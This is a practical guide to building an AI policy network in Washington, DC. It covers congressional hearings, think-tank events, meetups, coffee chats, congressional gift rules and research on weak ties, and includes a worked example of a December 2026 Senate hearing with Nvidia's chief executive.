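# Attending hearings, think-tank events and meetups in Washington to build an AI policy network

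## Why AI policy careers depend on contacts, and who gives this advice

Career advisers who help people enter artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States often tell them to attend congressional hearings, think-tank panels and informal gatherings in Washington, DC. Newcomers can learn at these events what the policy questions are and how people in government talk about them. They can also meet some of those people, who may later tell them about a job or answer an email.

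A *hearing* is a session, usually public, in which a congressional committee questions witnesses. At a *markup*, the committee amends a bill and votes on it. *The Hill* means Congress and the people who work there, and a *staffer* is an employee of a member of Congress or of a committee. A *think tank* is an organisation that researches policy and brings policymakers and experts together. A *meetup* is an informal gathering such as a happy hour, a discussion walk or a book launch.

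### Where federal AI policy takes shape

Congress passes laws and sets a federal budget of roughly $6 trillion a year. Its committees decide which bills go forward, and several of them work on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee handles research and industry standards, while House Energy and Commerce handles commercial regulation. The White House has only about 2,000 staff and cannot legislate, but the president can issue executive orders quickly, and bodies such as the Office of Science and Technology Policy steer the rest of the executive branch. Federal agencies carry out policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, inside the Department of Commerce, controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the government's evaluations of AI systems. Think tanks have no formal power, but their researchers develop proposals, try to get them to the right official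 at the right time, and often move into government themselves.

This map largely follows *The US AI policy landscape*, which the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in November 2025. The map will not stay accurate for long. *AI policy in the US government*, the nonprofit's current guide to the field, warns that departments restructure and officials leave, so the people who matter most one year may not matter the next.

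### Why contacts matter there

Members of Congress and senior officials don't have time to master every subject they deal with, and 80,000 Hours observes that they "rely heavily on people they trust" to form their views. Their staff are not much better placed, since many take on very broad portfolios early in their careers. Todd Moss, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, now runs an energy think tank. He says in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government* that statistical regressions were the standard tool at his earlier think tank, but he never saw a regression table in government. He got a steady stream of summaries instead, usually a page or less. An official who reads one page on a subject can hardly check the analysis behind it, so they have to judge it partly by who wrote it.

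80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* describes a case in which this trust helped shape a law. Julie Chon worked in finance for six years before joining the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, she got to know academics and financiers who had ideas for preventing another one, and she chose two of them to present to senators and staff. They helped make the case for strict regulation of derivatives, which was included in a draft bill soon afterwards and became an important part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Many economists must have had opinions about derivatives at the time, but these two knew a staffer who thought they would convince her colleagues. This is a success story, though, and meetings between experts and staffers that lead to nothing are rarely written up.

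80,000 Hours cites some harder evidence from research on lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell abruptly, by 24 percent on average, and stayed down. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. But these lobbyists had worked for the senator, often closely, so we can infer little from the finding about the value of having once talked to a legislative assistant after a panel.

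Contacts also matter for getting hired. Each of the 535 members of Congress runs a separate office, and the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's research arm, describes the search for staff as highly decentralised. An office may reassign a current employee, advertise through a subscription service or simply ask around, so the Service does not treat job advertisements as a full record of hiring. This evidence does not show how many openings go unadvertised. University at Buffalo's *The Beginner's Guide to Landing a Job on Capitol Hill* (2022) nevertheless claims that "the best jobs are rarely listed", while APSIA, an association of graduate schools of international affairs, says only that Hill openings "are not always advertised". Even when an office advertises, a recommendation can decide who gets an interview. In Roll Call's *Secrets From Capitol Hill's Back Rooms* (2014), a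 chief of staff recalls going through hundreds of résumés from a job bank and giving the first interviews to people who came with a word-of-mouth recommendation.

The person who passes on an opening may be only a *weak tie*, meaning an acquaintance rather than a close friend or colleague, but a recommendation probably requires a stronger tie. Thomas and Clein, in *How to Climb the Hill*, reviewed interviews conducted since 2023 with 74 congressional staffers and found that most had started with an internship, which led either to a job offer or to a referral from a former supervisor. Because everyone interviewed had found a job, the interviews cannot show how many interns did not. Still, they suggest that the most useful contact is someone who has watched the applicant work. Outsiders therefore face what *Congressional internships*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a catch-22: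 they need to know policy people to get a policy job, but they need a policy job to meet policy people. Internships are the usual way around this. Public events are another, and they are open to people no office has taken on yet.

After that, one job tends to lead to the next. Hill staffers commonly start in a member's personal office, doing administrative work and handling letters from constituents. They move to legislative work after a year or two, then to a committee once they know the right people. Junior think-tank researchers become congressional staffers, and some follow a senior colleague into a new administration, which *The US AI policy landscape* calls "riding the coattails". Elections and changes of administration end many of these jobs early, so people often have to look for work, and they turn to those they met in their previous job. Moss says he knew some now very influential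 people when they were congressional interns, and traded jokes and news with them for ten years.

The same turnover weakens a network, because contacts retire or lose their posts. Nearly all jobs in Congress are also partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that earlier ties to one party, even a donation, can effectively commit a person to it for many roles. A newcomer who meets people from only one party is therefore choosing that party, perhaps without noticing.

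### The two main advisers

Much of the advice on building an AI policy network comes from two organisations. One of them, 80,000 Hours, publishes career guides for people who want their work to do as much good as possible. It also runs a job board and offers free one-to-one advice, including introductions to employers and funders. Its newsletter had more than 500,000 subscribers by early 2026, according to its own *Many AI policy careers won't matter*. Its stated aim is to get capable people into jobs where they can reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its guide lists burnout and the chance of doing harm as drawbacks of government work, and suggests that people who find Washington's culture draining consider something else. The research behind the guides is modest. For *Congressional staffing*, its researchers spoke to four people and read several books and articles.

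The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022 and based in Washington, is more directly involved in filling policy jobs. Its main programme, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, is a fellowship that trains experts on AI and biosecurity and places them in the federal government or in think tanks. Placements last up to two years, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts the community of fellows and alumni at more than 100. Horizon also runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website with over a hundred guides to this kind of work, and a newsletter that draws on conversations with hundreds of hiring managers, policy leaders and applicants, a much broader base than four interviews.

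Both organisations recruit, which gives them a reason to make the field look welcoming. Horizon held an expenses-paid workshop in Washington in August 2026, and its part-time Career Accelerator offers participants up to $100,000 in career development funding. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) invites mid-career professionals, graduate students, professors and policy veterans who want to move into AI.

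80,000 Hours and Horizon are also connected to each other. 80,000 Hours recommends Horizon's fellowship and sends readers to Horizon's website for networking advice. They share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which has been the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) identified Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial backer and an early supporter of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and has its own policy interests. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) lists US AI policy among the new director's responsibilities.

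Tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who are also Open Philanthropy's main funders. More than half of the total came through donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor direct gifts through another charity, so the filings do not identify the original donors. Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

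This funding has drawn criticism. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Its reporter suggested that the network could draw attention away from other worries about AI and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon responds that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology.

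The dispute is about what fellows do once in office, and it bears only indirectly on advice about networking. Roll Call and APSIA have no stake in AI and give much the same account of how the Hill hires, so the claim that contacts matter does not depend on Horizon. There is much less outside support for the claim that a particular workshop or reception is worth attending. Some people in Washington also think the network has an agenda, which is useful to know before meeting people through either organisation.

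### What an event can test

A *fit test* is an activity that shows whether a person would like policy work and do it well. Horizon's guide on Emerging Tech Policy Careers groups these tests by how long they take: hours to days, weeks to months, and months to years. Attending an event is in the first group. A summer internship takes weeks to months, and a fellowship like Horizon's can take up to two years. It makes sense to start with the shortest tests, because someone who discovers a strong dislike of policy work in one evening can avoid spending a summer on it.

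An evening event can show people whether they stay interested through two hours on chip exports or model evaluations, and whether they enjoy the company. 80,000 Hours describes Washington as "heavy on networking, status, and influence", and receptions involve a lot of all three. But a bad evening doesn't necessarily mean that policy work is a poor fit. Receptions are only one part of it, and an agency or a think tank may suit someone who cannot bear them.

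Attending events doesn't show people what policy work is like day to day. Congressional interns spend much of their time answering phones. When Congress is in session, staffers often work more than 60 hours a week and handle several urgent matters at once with little guidance. Moss writes mostly one- and two-page memos, each for a particular person and never for publication, so even a regular at think-tank panels would see almost nothing of what he does. Gordon (2026), in *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, a guide for Horizon's newsletter, tells interns to notice whether legislative research energises them and whether communications work makes them miserable, but people who only attend events do neither kind of work.

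Enthusiasm after an event is also weak evidence that someone is suited to policy work. Horizon's workshop the previous year had 42 participants, and nearly 90% reported being more excited about a policy career afterwards, according to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). That is a good result for recruiting, but a response shared by nearly everyone barely helps identify who fits the work.

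Learning and meeting people also call for different events. At a hearing, a visitor can learn how members of Congress frame a question and which arguments they press on witnesses, but has to sit quietly. A book launch usually has less substance but is much better for conversation. TechCongress (2025), a fellowship that places technologists in Congress, published advice from an engineer who calls book launches "an integral part of the tech policy world" because researchers and practitioners gather there. The engineer also recommends writing early and often to learn the field, which requires no event. Meeting people is harder to do from a desk. One way is to send a *cold message*, an email or LinkedIn message to someone the sender has never met, but Gordon thinks a request does better when the sender can mention an earlier meeting. Gordon values events mainly because they lead to a *coffee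 chat*, a short one-to-one conversation to ask for information or advice, also called an informational interview.

The number of events a think tank holds does not show how much influence it has. Moss says that some think tanks with a record of changing policy hold no events and are barely known, while others put their effort into galas and armchair conversations with retired secretaries of state. Gordon suggests that interns settle on a specific aim, such as hearing about staff assistant openings in offices from their home state, before they choose whom to approach. An intern with that aim has little to gain from a panel on semiconductor policy, even if the speakers are good.

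## How to find, enter and use hearings, think-tank events and meetups

### Getting into a hearing

Most congressional hearings are open to anyone. *Strictly Congress*, a visitor's guide from Georgetown University's Government Affairs Institute, calls Congress one of the most accessible government institutions in the world. Committee rooms are easier to enter than the House and Senate chambers. According to U.S. Capitol Police's *Building Access & Hours*, visitors need a member of Congress to escort them into the House gallery and a pass from a senator's office to enter the Senate galleries. The office buildings where committees meet open to everyone at 7:30 a.m. on weekdays.

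Each committee publishes a calendar, and the U.S. House of Representatives lists its committees' schedules on the front page of its website. DC AI Guide, an online directory of local groups and events, recommends starting with the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, which both hold AI hearings regularly. House Energy and Commerce is also worth following. Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs and the House select committee on China deal with chip export controls, while the two judiciary committees deal with copyright. Someone who has settled on an issue needs to follow only two or three of these committees.

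Hearings are announced at short notice. The House Committee on Natural Resources' visitor guide, *About Meetings*, gives the minimum notice as one week for a hearing and three days for a markup. The committee posts the witness list only 24 to 48 hours ahead. Anyone who needs a sign-language interpreter should ask at least four business days ahead, which leaves about one working day to decide if the committee gives a week's notice. This committee mostly handles public lands and seldom AI, and its guide is dated (it still recommends Adobe Flash), so visitors should check the rules of the committee they plan to see, though the general pattern is similar across Congress.

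Visitors pass through a metal detector at the entrance to the building. The Natural Resources Committee opens its hearing room 15 minutes before the start, and seating is first come, first served. The room holds up to 60 people. Visitors can bring one small bag but no food, drink or signs. The committee also forbids using a mobile phone in the room, so a paper notebook is useful.

Some people pay others to queue for a hearing. Washington Express, a courier company, charges $60 an hour with a three-hour minimum, so a place in line costs at least $180. It takes orders until 6:30 p.m. the day before and does not always guarantee entry to high-profile events. There seems to be little reason for a newcomer to pay, since visitors have to keep quiet and the committee usually streams the hearing for free.

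For learning about policy, watching a hearing online is often better than attending, because a viewer can pause it, look up an unfamiliar term and skip the speeches. The Natural Resources Committee posts a recording about 24 hours after a meeting ends. Official transcripts take much longer. GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings* gives a usual delay of two months to two years, and some hearings never appear there. The stream mostly leaves out the rest of the room, including the staffers behind the members and the people talking in the corridor afterwards. It makes sense to watch two or three hearings online before attending one in person.

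### When Congress is in town

Committees hold most of their hearings while Congress is in session, and the published calendar is only a rough guide to when that will be. Roll Call's *Out of sight, out of mind?* (2026) calls the August recess one thing lawmakers can still count on, but other breaks arrive with little warning. On September 3, 2026, House Republicans scrapped the last two weeks of their schedule before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *House plans quick September exit* (2026) reported that this left a single week of votes, starting on September 14. A notice on House Press Gallery's *2026 House Calendar* (2025) then gave November 9 as the next expected voting day. Someone who came to Washington that autumn for House hearings would probably have found very few for seven weeks.

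Recess is a better time for coffee chats, because staffers who stay in Washington tend to be less busy. The office buildings stay open, but the House buildings' doors close at 5 p.m. instead of 7 p.m.

The current Congress is nearly over. The U.S. Senate's *Tentative Schedule* sets December 18, 2026 as the target for adjournment, and the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Brumidi Group's *2027 Congressional Calendar* (2026) combines both chambers' calendars for the new year in one document. Committees usually spend the first weeks of a new Congress receiving members and adopting rules, so February is a safer month than January for a trip built around hearings.

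The House will also change hands. Democratic Whip Katherine Clark's *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar* (2026) announces that Democrats will start work as the majority on January 3. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and hire most of the committee staff. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by that date, and select committees will lapse unless the new House renews them. A list of House committee contacts from autumn 2026 will need checking in February, and some of the Republican staffers on it will be looking for work.

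### A worked example: the Nvidia hearing

On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. PC Gamer's *Live* (Edser, Fox and colleagues, 2026) lists the hearing as "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls", with Huang as the only witness. Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Faces First Congressional Questioning* (2026) gave the starting time as 10 a.m. Senate office buildings open at 7:30, so a visitor could have waited indoors for two and a half hours. A paid line-stander would have billed three hours for that wait.

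Before a hearing on a bill, the most useful reading is the bill itself, especially the parts that set out who must do what. An oversight hearing like this one may have no bill, so a visitor could have read a summary of the current chip export rules and any written statement from the witness. Committees release statements at different times, and Natural Resources waits until the session has started.

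News previews can help you understand the politics of a hearing. Two days before this one, Newsroom America listed the lawmakers' main concerns: China's access to advanced chips, how indispensable Huang was to Nvidia, and a personal relationship that had raised security worries. It also reported that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican due to ask questions, had already said on television that Huang had "no credibility". Half an hour spent on a preview like this was enough to predict much of the hearing.

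The main thing to record at a hearing is who asks what. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that Huang's mistakes came more from arrogance than naivety, and Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) describes tough questioning from both parties, which a newcomer might not have expected from Republicans because President Trump had publicly supported Huang.

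A good note is short and ends in a question. One entry from that morning might read: "Scott (R-SC), smuggling. Huang: it happens, Nvidia complied, safeguards improving. Which safeguards, and who checks them?" The question is more useful than a transcript of the exchange because it gives the visitor something to research and, later, something specific to ask a staffer. Promises and dates also belong in the notes. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, so anyone following chip exports can keep that day free.

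Staffers sit behind the members. Some may be new to Congress, such as TechCongress fellows, who help staff hearings and are placed in equal numbers with Democrats and Republicans. A visitor can note which member a staffer is sitting behind and later look up that office's technology adviser in a staff directory. Walking up to the dais is a bad idea, and the Natural Resources Committee forbids it. The corridor is a better place for a brief introduction, though staffers often have to hurry to their next meeting.

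Much of the investigation was closed to visitors. House lawmakers had questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days earlier. Cameron's *Jensen Huang’s Congressional Hearing Descends Into Chaos Before It Begins* describes disputes between House committees over who would take part in that session. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear for classified hearing with House Intelligence Committee* reported that a classified session would follow. The public hearing was partly a performance for the cameras, so a visitor who took it for the whole inquiry would have been misled.

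Huang's hearing was good to watch online but a poor choice for a first visit. A subcommittee hearing on AI standards or government purchasing typically has several witnesses, often researchers or company policy staff, whose statements explain the subject in a few pages each. These hearings draw far less press, so seats are easier to get and a witness may well stay for a few minutes to talk.

### Think-tank events

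Think tanks advertise public events on their websites and in their newsletters. Newcomers to AI policy will soon come across the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which concentrates on defence, and the much larger and more general Brookings Institution. Registration pages normally show whether people can attend in person, by video or both. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* recommends subscribing to the newsletter of any think tank whose work is interesting and going to its events, since good conversations tend to start there.

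The simplest format is a panel of about an hour, followed by questions. In autumn 2025, the engineer who wrote about a TechCongress internship went to one on Capitol Hill, run by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, on whether federal IT systems were ready for AI. Staffers can walk to a panel on the Hill between meetings, while one across town at noon will draw more researchers and lobbyists.

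Conferences take longer, and their entry rules vary more. DC AI Guide listed the Future of Privacy Forum's annual gathering on June 10, 2026, which had panels on chatbots for young people and AI in managing workers, and no online option. Eight days later, about 200 engineers, policymakers and national security professionals met at the DC AI Security Forum to discuss topics such as protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. The forum was invitation-only, but people could apply for an invitation. Invitation-only events in Washington often allow this, so a newcomer with relevant technical experience should apply.

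The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, co-hosted Horizon's August workshop. Horizon (2026) set a June 21 deadline for applications, and according to Harvard's notice, applicants needed no policy experience. Attendees from the year before now work at or with the White House science office, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among others. But the organisers had picked these people from a pool of applicants, and some would have reached the same jobs without the workshop.

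The best preparation for a panel is to read something short by one of the speakers. This usually takes less than an hour and helps attendees notice when the speaker goes beyond the published argument or avoids part of it. It also helps with asking a question. Ashford's *How to Get the Most out of Networking Events* advises people to give their name and ask something that will interest others in the audience, without a speech about a favourite subject. At a panel on chip exports, someone could say, "I'm Ana Ruiz, and I design servers. Who would check where a chip is a year after its sale?" This takes about ten seconds and tells everyone in the room what Ruiz knows about, so people with the same interest can find her afterwards.

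Some discussions take place under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. If someone says the government lacks enough inspectors to trace exported chips, a participant could later write that, but attributing it to "a Commerce Department official" would break the rule. Posting a group photograph would also break it. Writing privately to the speaker about their own remark is fine. People tend to speak more frankly under the rule, so these sessions are often more informative than public panels, though hosts usually reserve them for invited guests.

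Ashford also recommends going to any reception before or after the event and talking to strangers there instead of the people one came with. A panel without a reception is not much better than a hearing for meeting people. An invitation can also hint at who will attend. *Welcome to Washington*, America's Future's invitation to a careers panel for newcomers, offered hors d'oeuvres and soft drinks and said the event was meant to comply with the reception exception in the congressional gift rules. Those rules limit what staffers can accept, so an organiser who includes such a notice probably expects some of them to come.

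### Meetups

Invitations to informal events spread through newsletters, group chats and event sites such as Luma. Beltway Bits, a weekly newsletter, lists technology and AI gatherings in Washington. Some newsletter writers also host events. Luma's *How to navigate Washington, Brussels and Silicon Valley in 2025* (2025) advertised an evening of short talks, questions and drinks that Mark Scott, who writes *Digital Politics*, organised with Katie Harbath. Subscribers to a writer's newsletter are likely to hear about such events early. Once someone registers for one event, the host can usually email them about the next.

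DC AI Guide listed 22 events between May 26 and July 28, 2026, and only one was invitation-only. That is weak evidence of how open the whole scene is, because a public directory misses private dinners. Many of the 22 had little to do with policy, including a webinar for parents and a class on building a personal website with AI. The AI Discussion Club's walks are free and meant for beginners, but one in May was about augmented-reality advertising, so it was not an obvious place to meet someone who works on AI legislation.

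The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, holds one of the largest parties in the field. IAPP's *CDT's Spring Fling* advertised the 2026 party for March 30, from 7 to 10 p.m. at a Washington bar, with over 500 privacy and AI leaders and tickets on sale at the door. It fell on the first day of a big privacy conference in the city, so many of the guests were probably visitors. At ten minutes per conversation, a guest could meet at most 18 people in three hours, less than 4 percent of the advertised crowd, so it makes sense to go with two or three people in mind to meet.

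Smaller recurring events may be better for someone starting out. Defense Tech DC met on the fourth Tuesday of May, June and July 2026, each time in a different bar or restaurant, and invited technologists, policymakers and government officials. A person who goes every month will see some of the same people again, which makes conversation easier. The group promised "no pitches, no asks", so it is the wrong place to hand out résumés.

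The TechCongress engineer went to a bar for the launch of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hosted the event. Many people at such an event will already share their worry, and a newcomer who goes only to events like this could come away thinking that most of Washington does too.

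Some gatherings are open only to people who already belong, so outsiders can't get in through a newsletter. TechCongress celebrated the end of its 2025 fellowship at a mini-golf bar, and the engineer was there as a departing intern. Interns and junior staff can also go to general events, such as an evening with online content creators at the Waldorf Astoria on June 18, 2026. PoPville's *The Future of News in a Social Media World* (2026) announced that free tickets would be available from a week before. The event was not about AI, but interns can meet junior staffers at such events, who are often the first to hear when an office is hiring at their level.

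People who dislike crowded bars can organise something themselves, such as a reading group or a dinner, as Ashford also suggests. Six people discussing a draft bill for two hours will get to know each other far better than they would at a party for 500. Hosting also gives them a reason to write to someone they would like to meet, and an invitation is easier to send than a request for help.

The hours in the table are rough estimates, which include waiting and light preparation but not travel.

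| | Hearing | Think-tank event | Meetup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | High, and about as good online | High if the visitor has read the speakers' work | Usually low, except at talks and reading groups |
| Meeting people | Poor; brief chances in the corridor | Good if there is a reception | Good, especially at small or regular events |
| Access | Open to all, first come, first served | Open registration, application or invitation | Mostly open registration; some private |
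| Hours needed | 3–5 in person, about 2 online | 2–3 for a panel, up to 8 for a conference | 2–3 |

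## Turning a first meeting into a working contact

People who meet at a reception rarely become working contacts unless one of them writes to the other afterwards and they have a longer conversation, usually over coffee.

### Arranging and holding a coffee chat

It helps to settle on a goal first. WashU's *Networking 101 for Government, Policy & Social Impact Careers* tells students to decide what they want to learn. Gordon suggests spending an hour on goals early in an internship, because a contact who knows exactly what an intern wants can mention an opening or suggest someone to talk to. Here are three vague goals, each paired with a specific one.

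| Vague | Specific | Whom to meet first |
|---|---|---|
| "Get a job on the Hill" | Hear about staff assistant openings in offices from my home state | Staff assistants in those offices |
| "Meet think-tank people" | Write one brief on chip exports and get comments from two researchers | Junior researchers who have published on chip exports |
| "See if policy suits me" | Find out how three agency employees spend an ordinary week | People in their first few years at an agency |

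The best people to start with are usually two or three years ahead of the newcomer. Their advice about getting hired is recent, and they are often easier to book than leading experts, according to Zershaaneh, who collected networking tips from 80,000 Hours' career advisers. Senior people may also be less interested in meeting new people. Researchers who studied contacts at two academic conferences found that professors interacted significantly less than other participants, perhaps because they already had the connections they needed.

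A shared background helps too. The Senate Employment Office's *Guide to Networking* recommends starting with offices from a state where one has lived, studied or worked, and says constituents may ask to talk to a member of their senator's staff. Someone from Ohio can therefore write to two Senate offices before meeting anyone in Washington.

At an event, two sentences are enough for an introduction, one saying who the person is and one saying what they are trying to find out. Ana Ruiz could tell a House staffer after the panel, "I'm Ana Ruiz, and I design servers. I'm trying to work out how Congress could check where exported chips end up." The staffer can respond to that, whereas "I'm hoping to get into AI policy" leaves him to think of something to say.

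As the conversation winds down, Ruiz can ask whether she may email him. She should write the next day, while he still remembers her:

> Hi Daniel,
>
> We met after yesterday's panel on chip exports. I'm the server designer who asked about checking a chip's location. You said your office keeps hearing opposite answers on whether that is technically possible, and I'd like to understand what you would need to know to settle it. Could I ask you about that, and about how you moved into policy, for 20 minutes next week? I can come to your building or call, whichever is easier.
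>
> Ana Ruiz

Ruiz reminds him where they met, mentions something he said and asks for very little time. She doesn't ask for a job or attach a résumé. If he doesn't answer within a week or so, she can send one reminder, but Zershaaneh advises against chasing people after that. George Washington University (2023) publishes sample messages for a reminder and for thanking someone who made an introduction.

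Before the chat, Ruiz should read the staffer's LinkedIn profile and look up what his boss has proposed on chip exports. Gordon warns that people can resent spending time on basic questions they have already answered online. Four or five questions are plenty for half an hour. The Senate Employment Office lists dozens, such as what a typical day is like, but the best ones depend on the person. Ruiz could ask this staffer, "When you need a technical answer by tomorrow, who do you call?" The staffer should do most of the talking, and Ruiz should finish on time even if the conversation is going well.

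Gordon thinks the most important question for a newcomer to ask may be "Is there anyone else I should talk to?" Most people name at least one person, and Ruiz can then mention the staffer when she writes to that person.

The Senate Employment Office recommends sending a thank-you note within one or two days. Ruiz should also write down the date, what she learned, whom the staffer suggested she talk to and anything she promised to do. A month later she can report back: "I talked to Priya, as you suggested, and she changed my mind about inspections." Many people skip this step, but it shows the staffer that his advice was useful and gives Ruiz a reason to write without asking for anything.

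Newcomers can often return a favour sooner than they expect. An engineer can explain in a paragraph why a tracking scheme would fail, and a student can pass on a job advertisement. Gordon reminds interns that others may soon ask them for help.

### Who may pay for the coffee

Congressional rules count a coffee as a gift, but an exception lets staffers accept non-cash gifts worth less than $50 if the giver is not a registered lobbyist, a foreign agent or an organisation that employs or retains one. Gifts from one source must also total less than $100 a year, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Highlights of the House Ethics Rules* (2025). The Senate Ethics Committee's *Gifts* lists nearly the same limits, though gifts under $10 generally don't count towards the annual total. Ruiz can therefore buy a staffer a coffee with her own money if she is not a lobbyist.

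A lobbyist can't buy a House staffer coffee. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) gives the example of a lobbyist who invites a staffer to discuss a bill over coffee. The staffer may go but has to pay for their own cup. Many technology companies employ lobbyists, and so do some universities and nonprofits, so people who plan to charge the coffee to an employer should first check whether it does.

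It is simplest for each person to pay for their own food and drink. Staffers may never ask for a gift, so a newcomer can offer once and should accept a refusal without fuss. At a business meeting, House staff may accept coffee and snacks but not lunch, and the House Ethics Committee counts even a hot dog as a meal, although another exception may apply. A small dinner is easier to host at home, because the Senate has an exception for hospitality in a private residence, paid for by an individual who isn't a lobbyist or foreign agent. The exception doesn't cover restaurants. Federal agencies have their own gift rules.

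### How much an event adds

Gordon's guide for interns, which Horizon published in June 2026, suggests that a coffee chat with someone the intern has chosen is worth much more than a typical conversation at a large, open event. It compares them in "microhires", each a one-in-a-million chance of eventually getting a job. The coffee chat might be worth 8,000 microhires and the event conversation perhaps 600. These numbers are a joking way to make a serious point, not measurements, and Horizon's editors warn that the guide contains "some wholly made-up data".

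Suppose someone has four conversations at a reception, each worth 600 microhires, for a total of 2,400. (A microhire is a one-in-a-million chance of a job.) If one of those conversations leads to a coffee chat, that adds 8,000, bringing the total to 10,400, or roughly a 1 percent chance of a job. More than three-quarters of that total comes from the chat.

But only part of the 8,000 is due to the event, because a cold message might have led to the same chat. The size of that part depends on how much more likely people are to agree to a chat after a meeting. Zershaaneh says the chances of a reply are always higher after a meeting or an introduction, but gives no figure.

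This example uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. Suppose a cold message takes half an hour to write and leads to a chat 20 percent of the time, and an evening event takes three hours. One person goes to the event, meets four people and writes to all of them afterwards. Another stays at home, writes cold to the same four people and uses the three hours to write to six more. Those ten cold messages produce two chats on average, worth 16,000 microhires.

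| Chance of a chat after meeting someone | Evening at the event | Evening of cold messages |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10,400 | 16,000 |
| 42.5% | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 60% | 21,600 | 16,000 |

On these assumptions, the event is the better choice only if meeting someone at least roughly doubles the chance of a chat. But if only 5 percent of cold messages succeed, ten of them are worth only 4,000 microhires, and the event does just as well even if meeting people doesn't make them any more likely to agree to a chat. So events are probably most useful to people whose cold messages go unanswered, such as those with no alumni network or home-state connection to mention. The comparison leaves out whatever people learn at the event, and it assumes there are always more good people to write to.

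Readers can replace the invented rates with their own by counting how many of their cold messages and how many of their post-event messages lead to a chat. Twenty of each won't give precise rates, but they would reveal a large difference between the two.

### What research says about weak ties and mixers

The best-known evidence that acquaintances help people find work comes from Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), which used a random sample of people in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Sullivan (2019), in *Strong results from weak ties*, reports that 56 percent of them had found the job through a personal contact. Of these, Granovetter found, about 17 percent saw the contact at least twice a week, 28 percent saw them once a year or less, and the rest fell in between. His explanation was that close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while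 acquaintances move in other circles. *Notes on The Strength of Weak Ties revisited* quotes a similar result for administrative and managerial employees, of whom 35.5 percent had used weak ties, 15.8 percent strong ties and 48.7 percent ties of intermediate strength.

This is only partly encouraging for someone who has met people once at an event. The contacts in Granovetter's study were often former colleagues, employers or college friends. The job changers rarely saw them any more, but had known them for longer than a single meeting.

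LinkedIn later provided a much stronger test, with results published in *Science* in 2022. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly varied which people its "People You May Know" feature recommended to more than 20 million members, so some members formed more weak ties than others. The researchers looked for cases in which a member joined a company at least a year after a contact had started there and at least a year after the two had connected. Strong ties seemed more useful in the raw data, but the randomised comparison reversed this. The chance of a job rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten and then fell. Contacts who seldom messaged each other helped more than those who messaged often. The chance of a job was still at most a few in a thousand for each new connection.

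The finding about weak ties probably applies to hearing about policy jobs, since a staffer outside a newcomer's usual circle is likely to know of openings that the newcomer's friends don't. Whether the finding applies to getting hired is less clear. LinkedIn's members work disproportionately in fields such as finance and technology, often for large companies. A congressional office is small and may rely on a recommendation, which an acquaintance can rarely give.

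Meeting new people at an event is also harder than it sounds. For *Do people mix at mixers?* (2007), Ingram and Morris held an 80-minute party for executives in a part-time business degree programme. The 92 participants wore electronic tags that recorded whom they faced for at least a minute. Beforehand, 95 percent had said that their main goal was some form of meeting new people. On average, they were already friendly with about a third of the guests. At any given moment, two people with a strongly positive relationship were 223 percent more likely to start talking than two with no relationship, and two with a merely positive one were 99 percent more likely.

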